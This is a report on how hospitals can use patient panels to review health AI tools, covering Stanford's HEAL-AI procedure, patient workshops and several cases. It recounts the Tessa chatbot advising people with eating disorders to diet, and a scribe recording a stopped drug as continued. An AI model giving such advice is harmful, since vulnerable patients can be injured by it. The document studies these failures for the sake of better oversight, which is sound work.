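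Lammons and colleagues, three involvement professionals and a member of the public, published their objections in September 2026. They warn that language models invent facts, sound confident when they are wrong and tend to flatter the user. The models' training text may also leave out or distort the lives of the groups Panelyze is supposed to add. The other two objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Simulated patients may displace real ones, especially where budgets are tight, and so provide "an elaborate and compelling route back to tokenism". Researchers would also no longer learn from meeting people who disagree with them, and patients would lose the confidence and friendships they gain from taking part.

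Their article makes an argument but does not test the platform, which they acknowledge could displace professionals like themselves. Steele and colleagues accept that they have not yet established whether personas are a reasonable stand-in for the people they resemble. Even if a panel matches the census in its proportion of Bengali women, those personas may not say what Bengali women in Tower Hamlets would say.

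A persona cannot represent anyone, because no patient chose it or can replace it. Researchers could test whether it can still provide useful information by giving a simulated panel and a human one the same tool and checking which of the problems they raised turned out to be real. Until someone does this, the reported overlap suggests that personas can find predictable problems, such as lost wages. Staff could reasonably use them to find confusing passages in a report before it goes to members, provided they tell the members. But a hospital needs patients for the topics that only the human panels raised, and it cannot know in advance what those will be. Lammons and colleagues sensibly propose putting any question that a person could answer from experience to at least one such person.

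## Reviewing one tool, step by step

Once a hospital has recruited and trained its panel members, it needs a routine for them to review a proposed tool and make a recommendation. One of the best documented routines is at Stanford Health Care, a group of hospitals in California that treats more than a million patients a year.

### The ethics lab and its patient panel

Stanford requires a formal review of proposed AI tools, called a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable models") assessment. Nigam Shah, its chief data scientist, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* that minor uses, such as transcribing a Zoom meeting, do not need one. For other uses, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) examines the ethical questions. HEAL-AI's findings feed into a wider evaluation that also covers usefulness, fairness and cost, according to Stanford Impact Labs'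 *Healthcare AI*.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthetist who treats children with heart disease, direct the lab. They have a $1 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*). Part of the money is for a playbook that other hospitals can follow.

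The lab's patient members form the Patient Partner Panel. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes ten volunteers who joined in autumn 2024 and take part in groups of four "every couple of months". Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*, which summarises an April 2026 editorial by Mello and colleagues, instead reports 14 recruits and monthly groups.

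The two accounts of how often groups meet may both be right. If four of ten members meet each month, each member attends about every two and a half months. The difference in membership is harder to explain. The panel may have grown since HEAL-AI wrote its description, or some of the 14 may have left.

Stanford recruited the members from its existing Patient and Family Partnership Program. One of them, Eric Gries, cared for his wife when she had a mechanical heart pump and then a transplant, and later for his brother-in-law, who also had a heart transplant. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* describes him as "handpicked by Stanford". People like Gries know the hospital's routines extremely well, which Mello considers one of the panel's strengths.

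The alternative is to recruit through outside organisations, as the Tower Hamlets team did. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting whoever is easiest to reach tends to favour patients who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already use the health system. This matters for a tool that deals with insurance, because a person who gave up on treatment after an insurer refused to pay is less likely to be volunteering at the hospital.

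All members had in-person training in the basics of AI and can attend further events at Stanford. Some had long careers in computer science and others were new to the subject. Members are paid for their time.

### A tool that chooses which insurance denials to appeal

American insurers often require approval before a treatment and may refuse to pay for it. In Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026), Mello says that about half of these denials are overturned on appeal, but Stanford has too few staff to appeal them all. One AI tool therefore uses past results to identify the denials an appeal is most likely to reverse. Another finds missing information in the patient's record and drafts the appeal letter.

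HEAL-AI assessed the two functions together. Its *Resources* lists the report as one of three published examples. The other two cover a tool that helps radiologists write reports and a tool that turns clinic visits into notes. In June 2026, Mello spoke of both appeals tools as tools the hospital has, so Stanford did not reject them.

The lab reports some of what it learned in a later policy brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). Some of the administrative staff who prepare insurance requests at Stanford, according to the brief, had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it goes wrong. This is serious because a person who doesn't know that the software can invent a medical detail is unlikely to look for one in a fluent letter. The brief adds that a tool that learns from what its users accept may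 get worse if staff keep accepting faulty drafts.

Neither the brief nor Mello's interview attributes any finding about these tools to patients, so these sources do not show what the panel contributed. The lab's general procedure shows where panel members could have had an influence. The members' questions and comments in the rest of this section are invented.

### Explaining the tool

According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, an assessment begins with an intake interview, in which the ethics team asks the people proposing the tool how it works and how staff would use it. The hospital's data scientists and clinical quality leaders help the team understand the answers. The team then writes a plain-English explainer for the patients that covers what the tool does, why its proposers think it is valuable, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff.

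It is better for the ethics team to write this than the proposers, who would probably be faster and make fewer technical mistakes but want the hospital to approve the tool. This doesn't fully protect against bias, because the team still gets most of its facts from the proposers. As Mello put it in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, it is easy for hospital staff to "fall in love with technological solutions".

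An explainer can promote a tool using only true statements. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 denials a month, half of which an appeal would reverse, and has enough staff to appeal 300. If staff choose at random, they win 150 appeals. If they use the tool to choose and 70% of the appeals succeed, they win 210. The explainer could truthfully report 60 more successful appeals a month. But 290 winnable denials would still go unchallenged. The hospital could also win 60 more appeals without the tool by hiring enough people to appeal another 120 denials chosen at random. Panel members who read only about the 60 additional wins would have no reason to ask about the unchallenged denials or the option of hiring more staff.

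Even the assumption that half of all denials are winnable is uncertain. Success rates cover only denials that somebody thought worth appealing, and those may be stronger cases than the rest. The rates also vary widely, and the policy brief cites one of nearly 82% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans.

A hospital that copies Stanford's explainer should therefore add what the proposers don't know, what else the money could buy and who gains financially. It could also have members read only a bare description of the tool and write down their questions before they read the rest. Another reason to do this is that people who are given a conclusion tend to confirm it, as Mello points out, and patients are just as prone to this. For the same reason, Mello suggests that when an insurer's AI would refuse a request, the human reviewer should get a fresh file without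 the AI's summary.

### The small-group discussion

Four panel members meet on Zoom with a moderator from HEAL-AI. They think aloud about what could go wrong and how they would want the hospital to respond. The lab wants to ask patients about matters that staff might otherwise assume they understand, such as when a tool needs patients' consent and how to balance false positives against false negatives.

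For the appeals tool, a false positive is a denial that staff appeal without success. A false negative is a winnable denial that they do not appeal. The first wastes some staff time, while the second could leave a patient without a drug or with a large bill. A billing department that measures its success rate has a reason to avoid false positives, but patients may well care more about avoiding false negatives.

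A group of four gives each person time to speak, and people can criticise the hospital more easily when no professionals are present, but nobody may be able to answer a technical question. Some researchers put patients and professionals in the same group. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, two patient advocates joined a session with two health care providers, two developers, an ethicist and a policy expert. The study's other two groups had no patient advocates. In a mixed group, a developer can correct a misunderstanding at once, but two advocates among eight people may find it hard to keep the discussion on what worries them. A hospital could get most of the benefits of both approaches by asking a data scientist to join the patients for the last 15 minutes.

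A group made up only of patients can still be unequal. Jaiswal and colleagues observe that power in such projects tends to favour researchers and technologists unless the patients are considerably privileged themselves. On a panel that includes retired computer scientists, the moderator may need to stop one of them from becoming the expert the others turn to with their questions.

Moderators can also do harm by closing a topic too early. A member might ask why the hospital doesn't simply employ more people to write appeals. The moderator, with six more questions to cover in the hour, might reply that staffing is outside the scope of the review and move on. The moderator may be right, but the member has raised the main alternative to the tool, and unless the moderator writes it down, the committee that could act on it will never hear of it. Lysen and Wyatt's complaint that organisers decide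 what counts as relevant applies to a single remark as much as to a whole consultation.

*Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged*, a study of patients in the Toronto area, used an open-ended guide and mostly let participants steer the discussion towards what mattered to them. The participants had first completed a teaching module on AI, and they disagreed with one another, which suggests that they did not feel obliged to agree. With such an open guide, a lively group may spend the whole hour on privacy and never discuss which denials to leave alone. Reviews of different tools also become harder to compare.

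A sensible compromise is to begin with the questions members wrote beforehand, then go through the moderator's list. If a question is out of scope, the moderator should record it and name someone to answer it. HEAL-AI still lists its moderator's guide as "coming soon", so other hospitals cannot yet copy how Stanford moderates these discussions.

### Interviews with developers and staff

The ethics team also interviews eight to ten people individually about each tool, drawn from those proposing it, those who use or would use it, and patients. The interviews cover benefits, risks and burdens, privacy, consent, openness, cost, bias, fairness and how people work with the software. HEAL-AI presents the number of interviews as a compromise between hearing a range of views and finishing quickly.

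Ten interviews across three groups cover only three or four people in each. This is enough to discover that some administrative staff do not understand generative AI, but not to tell whether that is one in ten of them or most. If the proportion affects the recommendation, the hospital should follow the interviews with a short survey of everyone who would use the tool.

The order of the interviews and the patient discussion matters, because a team that interviews the developers first can tell patients what the developers said but may have no time to go back with the patients' questions. For the appeals tool, a patient on the panel might ask who checks that each letter is true. A developer would probably reply that a staff member reads every letter before it goes out. Only an interview with that staff member would reveal that she does not know what kind of mistake to look for, and the interview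 would be much less useful without the patient's question.

It is better to hold the patient discussion early and leave at least a few staff interviews until afterwards, so that the team can ask staff the patients' questions and send the answers to the members with the draft report. Otherwise the report may list the patients' questions as "concerns" when someone could have answered them by telephone.

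### From transcript to draft report

The lab analyses the transcripts of the interviews and the patient discussion using thematic content analysis. Researchers label each passage by subject, group the labels into broader themes, and compare what different people said about each theme. HEAL-AI looks especially for places where the values and expectations of developers, staff and patients differ. It has published a template for the analysis, so another hospital could follow this step fairly closely.

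Sorting remarks by theme makes it easy to lose a disagreement. Suppose three of the four members are content for the hospital to appeal the denials it is most likely to win. The fourth objects that people with rare diseases will score badly because few similar appeals exist, and that they would be harmed most by going without treatment. A draft might read, "Patients supported the approach but raised some concerns about fairness." This is accurate, but the committee couldn't tell from it what she objected to or what would satisfy her.

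The report could instead state how many members took each view and give the dissenter's reason in her own words. With only four people in the group, colleagues may guess who she is, so the team should let her check the passage and ask whether she is happy for it to appear. The report should not describe her as "25% of patients", because that would suggest a survey.

As a safeguard at this stage, Stanford lets all panel members read the draft and suggest revisions, including those who were not in the discussion. They may notice something that the four participants missed, although only those four can tell whether the draft summarizes the discussion faithfully. A panel of AI ethics experts also checks whether the report is complete and its recommendations are strong enough.

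HEAL-AI's description of the procedure does not cover what happens when the ethics team disagrees with a member's revision. A hospital that adopts the procedure should respond to these revisions in writing, as it should to any other suggestion from members. If the experts' comments have changed a passage about patients' views, the hospital should also show members the final version.

The report also needs to show who made each point. The policy brief on insurance had no particular reason to do this, since its readers were policymakers. But a hospital committee should be able to see whether a warning came from a developer, three administrators or a patient, because checking it will require different evidence in each case. If the report presents every point as the ethics team's own, the hospital will later find it very hard to tell whether patients influenced anything.

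### The recommendation and the decision

The ethics team delivers the final report to the proposers and to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the hospital will use the tool. The patient panel is therefore advisory, and its views reach the committee through a report written by someone else. A simple improvement would be to let a panel member present the patients' part of the report in person. The committee could then question her directly and would find it harder to overlook the patients' views.

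HEAL-AI describes its approach as coaching. It gives the proposers direct feedback to help them make "the strongest possible case" for their plan, and says it also sometimes helps the hospital say no. Coaching lets the proposers fix problems before the committee meets. For example, if patients worry about invented facts in appeal letters, the proposers can add staff training to the plan. But a lab that has spent weeks improving a proposal may find it hard to recommend against it. The committee can guard against this by asking to see the original objections as well as the improved plan.

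The report can come too late to have almost any effect. STAT describes Stanford as consulting patients before it rolls tools out, but HEAL-AI's procedure also allows for tools that are already in a pilot. In that case, the team interviews people who are using the tool, and they know things no one could have predicted from a proposal. But by then the report has the same problem as a panel that meets after the contract is signed, and the hospital may also have begun to count on the extra income from its appeals.

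The report can still change how the hospital uses the tool. The policy brief recommends that hospitals and insurers train the people who use these tools, collect their reports of invented facts, and work with vendors to update the software when coverage rules change. It also warns that if an insurer has usually rejected appeals for a certain treatment, an appeals tool learns to give new denials of that treatment a low score. Staff then stop appealing them, so the insurer faces no consequences for refusing and the tool gets no examples of successful appeals that might raise the score. The hospital could test for this by appealing a small random sample of low-scoring denials each month.

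Panel members may reasonably expect to hear whether the committee accepted such conditions. Stanford's published procedure ends when the team delivers its report and does not mention telling the panel what the committee decided. A hospital should add this step, because the Newcastle group complained about not hearing back.

### Whether patients slow the review

HEAL-AI designed its assessments to take no more than 30 days. In their editorial, Mello and colleagues write that after a year patients were providing useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". Mello and Char, who run the programme, wrote the editorial with two panel members, Sudip Nag and Chiquita Tuttle. All four know the work well, but they also have a stake in its success. Stanford could settle whether involving patients delays assessments by publishing how many days each review took and how many of those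 the team spent waiting for patients.

The claim is plausible because the patient discussion can take place during the staff interviews, but 30 days is tight. If the team takes a week to write the explainer and gives members another week to read it, the discussion happens around day 15. The remaining interviews and the analysis could easily take until day 24, which leaves members and experts four days to comment and the team two days to revise. A member who goes into hospital that week will miss her chance to correct the draft. For a non-urgent tool, the hospital could allow six weeks and lose very little.

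## What patients and community members ask that technical reviewers do not

Patient discussion can add days to a review, which is worthwhile only if members raise something that clinicians and data scientists would have missed. Technical reviewers usually ask how accurate a tool is, whether it fits the staff's workflow and whether outsiders could steal the data. They also ask about drift, a loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change.

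Most published research concentrates on the first of these questions. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade site, cites a review by Bedi and colleagues in which 95.4% of evaluation studies focused mainly on accuracy. Only 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity, 4.6% considered deployment, and 5% used data from real patient care. A careful hospital committee will ask about more than accuracy, but it has to start from the published evidence.

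Patients' questions mostly fall into six kinds. The table sets each beside the nearest technical question, in invented wording.

| Kind of question | A technical reviewer asks | A patient or community member asks |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | How well does the tool predict the outcome? | Is that the outcome we need help with? |
| What happens next | Does the output reach staff at the right time? | What will somebody then do to me or for me? |
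| Errors | How many are there, and is the number rising? | Who gets hurt when it is wrong? |
| Refusal and appeal | Does a clinician check the output? | Can I say no, and who will correct a mistake about me? |
| Data | Are the records secure? | Who else will use them, and who profits? |
| The clinician | How much time does the tool save? | Will my doctor still listen to me? |

### Five tools and 17 patients and relatives

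*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour workshop with 17 patients and relatives at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area. Facilitators took about a minute to describe each of five AI tools to groups of two to four people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be with each tool, then discussed it.

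| Tool | Average comfort | One participant's question or comment |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe that listens to a visit and writes the notes | 4.24 | When does the note go into my chart, and can I read it first? |
| Software that finds a slipped disc the radiologist had missed | 4.00 | How accurate is it, in percentages? |
| A system that prompts a doctor to offer an HIV test | 3.94 | How did it decide, and from what information? |
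| A chatbot that comments on a patient's records and results | 3.68 | How does it allow for different diets and lifestyles? |
| A virtual human that delivers a diabetes diagnosis with no doctor present | 1.68 | I would not want to hear from AI that I had a brain tumour. |

Several of these questions are technical. Another participant raised what a data scientist would call a question about subgroup performance. They worried that developers might choose the wrong people to train the radiology software on, because "what may look normal for some people could be different for others."

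Other questions were about control. Participants wanted to hear about the scribe before the appointment so they had time to think about it. One asked whether patients would gain anything if the virtual human mined their data. A security review would establish who can open the records, but it could easily leave out the question of who benefits from them.

The virtual human's score is too low to be explained by chance, but the differences between the other four tools are small for a group of 17. Eleven participants had at least a master's degree, and the workshop was open only to English speakers. The facilitators asked what participants would need to know, what benefits and concerns they saw, and how they would want to receive results. They did not ask whether a hospital should spend the money on something else, so it is unsurprising that the five themes Foresman and colleagues report (validation,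 usability, transparency, opportunities and privacy) do not include that question. The workshop also had no parallel group of clinicians or data scientists, so it cannot show that their questions would have been different.

### How far lay and clinical judgements differ

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares how clinicians and non-clinicians rated the way two AI tools for emergency triage communicated with patients. Non-clinicians gave one tool lower marks than clinicians did on all six aspects of the dialogue. They gave the other tool lower marks for trust and medical jargon, but higher marks for relevance, coherence, fluency and clarity. Doctors may overlook jargon because they have used it every day for years. The non-clinicians rated only the dialogue, so the study cannot show how they would have judged the medical advice.

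Patients can be more lenient judges of health AI than physicians. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), on generative AI for people managing type 2 diabetes, found that patients liked the tools most for their convenience. It concludes that patients compared AI with having no information, whereas physicians compared it with good clinical advice. Patients also tended to trust a tool that seemed helpful and responded well to their language. The two groups did not assess the same answers, so the method may explain part of the difference. Even so, a panel should be wary of a chatbot that patients enjoy using, since a convenient, pleasant answer may still recommend the wrong dose.

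Lay and technical reviewers sometimes agree. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes work by Bonnie Armstrong and colleagues at Stanford, in which lay readers and radiologists reached similar judgements when they used the same rubric to score imaging reports that AI had rewritten for patients. The rubric may have produced some of this agreement by giving both groups the same criteria. A panel that gives its patient members a finished rubric will not learn which questions they would have asked without it.

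### Whether the tool solves the right problem

Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, five developers, a health care provider, an administrator and a data curator discussed which problems AI should solve. The study's two patient advocates were not in this group.

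One idea in Houston was to use demographic factors to predict which patients would miss their appointments. For a clinic trying to avoid wasted slots, the obvious remedy is to double-book the ones likely to be missed. Michele Samorani and colleagues tested this remedy on data from a clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. They found that software that double-booked the patients most likely to be absent would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. Someone who takes two buses to the clinic and loses half a day's pay might say that the problem is getting there. Staff could then use the same prediction to decide whom to offer transport or a telephone appointment.

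Community organisations can raise such points before anyone has built or bought a tool. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a method for testing health chatbots that starts by asking civil society organisations what their communities need. Community members are then paid to evaluate the chatbots' answers. It matters who chooses the test questions, because a chatbot that does well on everything a doctor would think to ask could still do badly on what people actually type. For example, a woman who wants to know whether she can fast during Ramadan while taking metformin may not phrase this as a question about blood sugar.

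### What happens next and who bears the errors

Patients at Stanford have influenced decisions about matters including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's notice of STAT's May 2026 article. Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many false alarms that they stop responding to real ones. The notice does not describe what patients said about these matters or what Stanford changed as a result.

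Clinicians worry about alert fatigue and missed diagnoses too. The Houston discussions covered a sepsis model that had caused alarm fatigue after poor validation. Overnight blood draws seem more likely to come up when a patient is on the panel. Suppose the data team finds that the invented deterioration alert would catch 20 more of the 500 patients who got worse if nurses also took blood at four in the morning. The 9,500 patients who did not get worse would lose sleep as well, and a confused man might take the nurse for an intruder, but the team sees no downside. The extra blood test may still be worthwhile, but the panel can weigh these harms only if somebody mentions them.

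Technical reviewers usually consider workflow, but patients may know parts of it better than staff do. In the editorial that the Freeman Spogli Institute summarises, Mello and colleagues write that people with long experience of the hospital's care can point out problems in the workflows that AI is entering. Nurses know their own shifts very well, but a patient who has spent three weeks on the ward has seen all the shifts and knows what gets lost at handover.

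A small error can matter a great deal to the patient. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." An accuracy measure based on word counts would record one mistake in a long note. A patient would want to know who reads the note next, since a doctor who had never met her might renew the prescription. However, Yazdany is a clinician and recognized the danger without a panel's help.

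Panels also have to consider how to divide errors between people. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes an argument by Jonathan Birch and colleagues that medical decisions made with AI must account for patients' values. A doctor might set the AI's threshold for flagging a problem according to how each patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. This could work for a suspicious spot on a scan, which a doctor can discuss with one patient, but it is harder with a ward alert, because extra alerts for a patient who prefers caution take a nurse away from somebody else.

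### Refusal, appeal and the use of data

The visit-note tool HEAL-AI assessed is called DAX Copilot. Stanford Health Care's *What Is DAX Copilot?* tells patients they will be notified before recording starts. Patients may still not have a real chance to refuse, especially if the doctor is already holding the phone.

Many patients in a study by Lawrence and colleagues wanted a clear way to opt out of having their appointments recorded, and asked whether they could withdraw consent later, according to the British health technology site HTN (2026). TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* reports that researchers recommend letting patients consent to recording for some kinds of visit and not others. For example, a woman might let software record an appointment about her ankle but refuse when she comes in after a miscarriage.

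A health system can ask patients about these worries without letting them decide whether to use the tool. UC Davis Health in California was already preparing to introduce an AI scribe when it emailed more than 9,000 patients, of whom about 1,900 replied. Nearly half thought the tool would improve care, though patients also had concerns about accuracy, privacy and being recorded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. Leaders said the answers influenced how they introduced the scribe and explained it to patients.

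Patients who set their own agenda have asked for more. The Light Collective, the American advocacy group that Andrea Downing helped to found in 2018, began its Patient AI Rights Initiative in 2023. Ostherr, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum*, describe how the group drafted a framework from patient-led research and from public and private comments. It then brought together 12 people with lived experience, who met regularly from December 2023 to June 2024 and wrote a white paper setting out seven rights:

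1. Patient-led governance.
2. An independent duty to patients.
3. Transparency.
4. Self-determination.
5. Identity, security and privacy.
6. A right of action.
7. Shared benefit.

Transparency and privacy were also themes at MedStar, but patient-led governance and a right of action (what people can do when AI harms them) were not. One explanation is that MedStar's facilitators chose the tools and the prompts, whereas The Light Collective chose its own subject. Another is that all 12 members of the cohort had already worked to make patients partners in research, so they had probably thought about power for years. Two of the people who wrote the account with Ostherr belong to the group.

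These rights are too general for a panel to decide from them alone whether a hospital should use a particular tool, but the panel can use them to write questions about it. For the insurance-appeals tool in the Stanford review, members could ask how a patient would find out that the software had rated her appeal not worth making, and whether she could ask a person to review that rating.

The students who heard Downing speak about the initiative also noticed that health AI was personal for the advocates, who had a great deal to gain or lose. The students' course readings had treated it as a technical, ethical or regulatory problem.

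### What the tool does to the conversation

In its description of Copilot, Stanford also assures patients that the software can tell "friendly chitchat" from important health information. A patient may wonder what the software counts as chitchat. If a widower mentions while putting on his coat that he has given up cooking, the software may treat the remark as chitchat, even though his doctor may recognize it as the first sign of depression.

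Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* warns that AI notes can leave out a patient's emotional tone and hesitation. It adds that people who feel watched, or who sense that the software is reshaping their story, may start withholding parts of it. HTN's headline on the study by Lawrence and colleagues similarly reports that patients were likely to censor themselves about mental and sexual health.

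If patients withhold sensitive information, the usual accuracy test will miss it. The test compares the note with what the patient said in the room, so a note can be accurate even if the patient did not mention her drinking. The data team could look for the problem indirectly, for example by checking whether doctors record fewer sensitive diagnoses after the launch, but they would have to suspect it first. A patient member could alert them to it.

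Stanford's radiology-report tool, RadiRead, raises a different version of the question because patients never see it. HEAL-AI's list of published assessments does not summarise what patients said about this tool or about Copilot. At MedStar, participants accepted AI in radiology as long as the physician remained closely involved, and one wanted to know whenever the AI had found something. A panel could therefore ask whether the radiologist looks at the scan before reading the software's draft. A radiologist who reads the draft first may be checking its wording more than the scan, and a patient told that a doctor "reviewed" her images could not tell whether this had happened.

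### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa while it was preparing to close its telephone helpline. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate who had had an eating disorder, tried it that May. The chatbot's replies included advice that she could safely lose one or two pounds a week, and that she should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and weigh herself weekly. Maxwell described this on Instagram on 29 May. The Daily Dot reported that a NEDA executive first called her account a lie, then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

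The chatbot Tessa gave much the same advice that doctors give people who need to lose weight. A reviewer who checked its replies against standard guidance on dieting might well have marked them correct, but following them could make someone with anorexia more ill.

Researchers had tested Tessa more thoroughly than most health chatbots. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2022, with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, and after three and six months they were somewhat less preoccupied with their weight and shape than the women on a waiting list. The developers had also read more than 50,000 comments from users and found places where the chatbot's replies unintentionally encouraged harmful behaviour.

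All this testing used a version that could send only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a generative AI feature. NEDA said it had not been told about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the upgrade. The trial had also studied women at risk of an eating disorder who did not yet have one, whereas people who were already ill could use the public version. The earlier tests therefore did not cover the software Maxwell used or people with her history.

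A patient panel that read the trial results in 2022 would have had little reason to object. A panel that tried the chatbot again after the upgrade could probably have found the fault in minutes, because a member who had been ill would know what she used to ask. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also tried Tessa and received similar advice, so lived experience was not the only way to find the fault. A technical reviewer could have prevented the harm by asking whether Cass had changed the software since the trial and blocking the new version until someone had tested it.

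Maxwell's experience gave her a reason to try the chatbot, and she had no obligation to NEDA or Cass. A hospital could imitate this by giving patients on its review panel access to each new version of a chatbot and asking them to use it as they would have when they were most unwell. Some would find that distressing, so they should be free to refuse, and someone should be available to talk to them afterwards.

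### The algorithm that mistook cost for need

The most famous discovery of a wrongly chosen problem in health AI came from researchers working with data. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. Obermeyer, a physician, discusses the algorithm in an interview in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

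Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complicated illnesses. It scored each patient by predicting how much their care would cost in the following year. The researchers obtained the scores and records of almost 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital, about 6,000 of them Black, and compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

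The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would have found little wrong. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A low predicted cost could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or that she was not getting treatment. The researchers estimated that if the programme had chosen patients by their health instead, the Black share of those who automatically qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

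A patient panel could not have found this gap by discussing its own experience. A Black woman with diabetes and kidney disease would not have known that the programme existed, let alone that a healthier white man with the same score was in it. Even if she had suspected unfairness, she could not have compared thousands of scores or ruled out other explanations. Changing the algorithm was also a job for engineers. The researchers worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which greatly reduced the bias.

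But a panel could have asked what the score predicted. If staff had answered "next year's costs", any member who had skipped a prescription because of the price could have replied that people who spend little are not always well. The reply would have given the data team a reason to compare scores with illness, but it would not have shown whether there was a gap or how large it was.

Whether a member would have asked depends heavily on the explainer. The statement that the algorithm "identifies high-risk patients" would have sounded reasonable, and patients would have had no more reason than doctors to question it. An explainer should therefore name the exact quantity a tool predicts and, if that quantity stands in for something else, say what. Tech for Humanity Lab's *Addressing Bias in AI Healthcare* lists such substitutes, known as proxy variables, among the sources of bias in health AI.

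Plenty of people without lived experience of the programme could have asked the same question, including any data scientist who looked at the label on the output. But many hospitals used the algorithm for years, which suggests that someone also has to find the answer odd. A person who has gone without care because of its price is perhaps more likely to notice that.

### Questions that a good clinician or ethicist would also ask

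Ethicists, clinicians and legal scholars also raise the subjects that patients ask about. An ethicist would raise most of the questions about refusal, fairness and data without help from patients. HEAL-AI's staff interviews already cover privacy, consent, cost and bias. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies*, the legal scholars Gerke and Simon (2025) make recommendations about consent to recording and the patient-clinician relationship. A good clinician would ask what happens after an alert and who might act on a mistaken note. *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* covers harms, privacy, access and liability in its interviews with perinatal patients, health professionals and AI developers.

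Professionals may lack the time to ask such questions or have reasons to avoid them. The clinician who championed the alert knows that false alarms tire nurses, but she may not want to dwell on this in front of the committee. If the hospital's main problem is that nobody asks these questions, it could appoint a sceptical clinician from another department to every review. This would be cheaper than a patient panel and might catch many of the same faults.

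Patients are harder to replace when a question depends on something staff do not see. A nurse who finds a patient asleep at six does not know that he lay awake from four until half past five. A doctor can't easily learn what a patient chose not to tell her. The lithium patients who took their tablets only before a blood test, and the drug-trial participants who lied about other medicines, hid this from the people studying them.

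Patients may also give different answers to a question that everyone asks. In the Houston study, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about whether to notify patients when AI plays a part in their care. Two advocates are too few to show what patients in general want, and Ulizio and colleagues call for more research. But both sides had clearly thought about the question, and a committee of clinicians alone would have heard only one of the answers. Similarly, a hospital lawyer could write an excellent consent form for the visit-note tool without learning that some patients would sign it and then say less to their doctor.

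## Turning experience into criteria a tool can pass or fail

A committee can sympathise with everything a patient says and still approve a tool unchanged, because nobody has worked out what result would count against it. To avoid this, a panel can turn a member's remark into a requirement by stating the harm the member has in mind, finding a measure of that harm, setting a limit and naming who will check.

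### Three remarks about the alert

Suppose three members of the panel on the deterioration alert make the remarks below. The limits are invented too.

| Remark | Harm | Measure | Limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother doesn't speak English. Will it notice when she gets worse?" | The alert misses more of the patients who need an interpreter | Sensitivity for patients with and without an interpreter | A gap of no more than five percentage points | A data analyst who does not report to the alert's clinical champion |
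| "A machine by my bed beeped for an hour and nobody came." | A patient gets worse while an alert goes unanswered | Minutes from the alert to a nurse's arrival | 15 minutes for nine in ten alerts, by day and by night | The deputy chief nurse, every month |
| "They'll look at the screen and stop looking at me." | Staff pay less attention to a patient with a low score | None that captures it fully | Nobody refuses to call a doctor because the alert has not gone off | A patient member who interviews ten patients a month |

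The alert fails the interpreter requirement because, in the invented test, it caught 60% of the patients who needed an interpreter but 85% of the others. The remark may also help staff find the cause. The software uses nursing notes, and a nurse who cannot talk to a patient has less to write down.

Suppose the vendor works on this and the new version catches 82 of the next 100 such patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 88%, so the tool may not meet the requirement even though it appears to pass. The requirement should therefore state how many patients the test needs and what the hospital will do until it has them, such as running the alert on only one ward.

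During a silent trial, staff do not see the alerts, so the hospital cannot check how quickly nurses arrive until the alert is live on the first ward. Days and nights need separate limits, because quick responses during the day could hide slow ones at night. If the hospital misses either limit, the cause may well be staffing, which a new version of the software would not fix.

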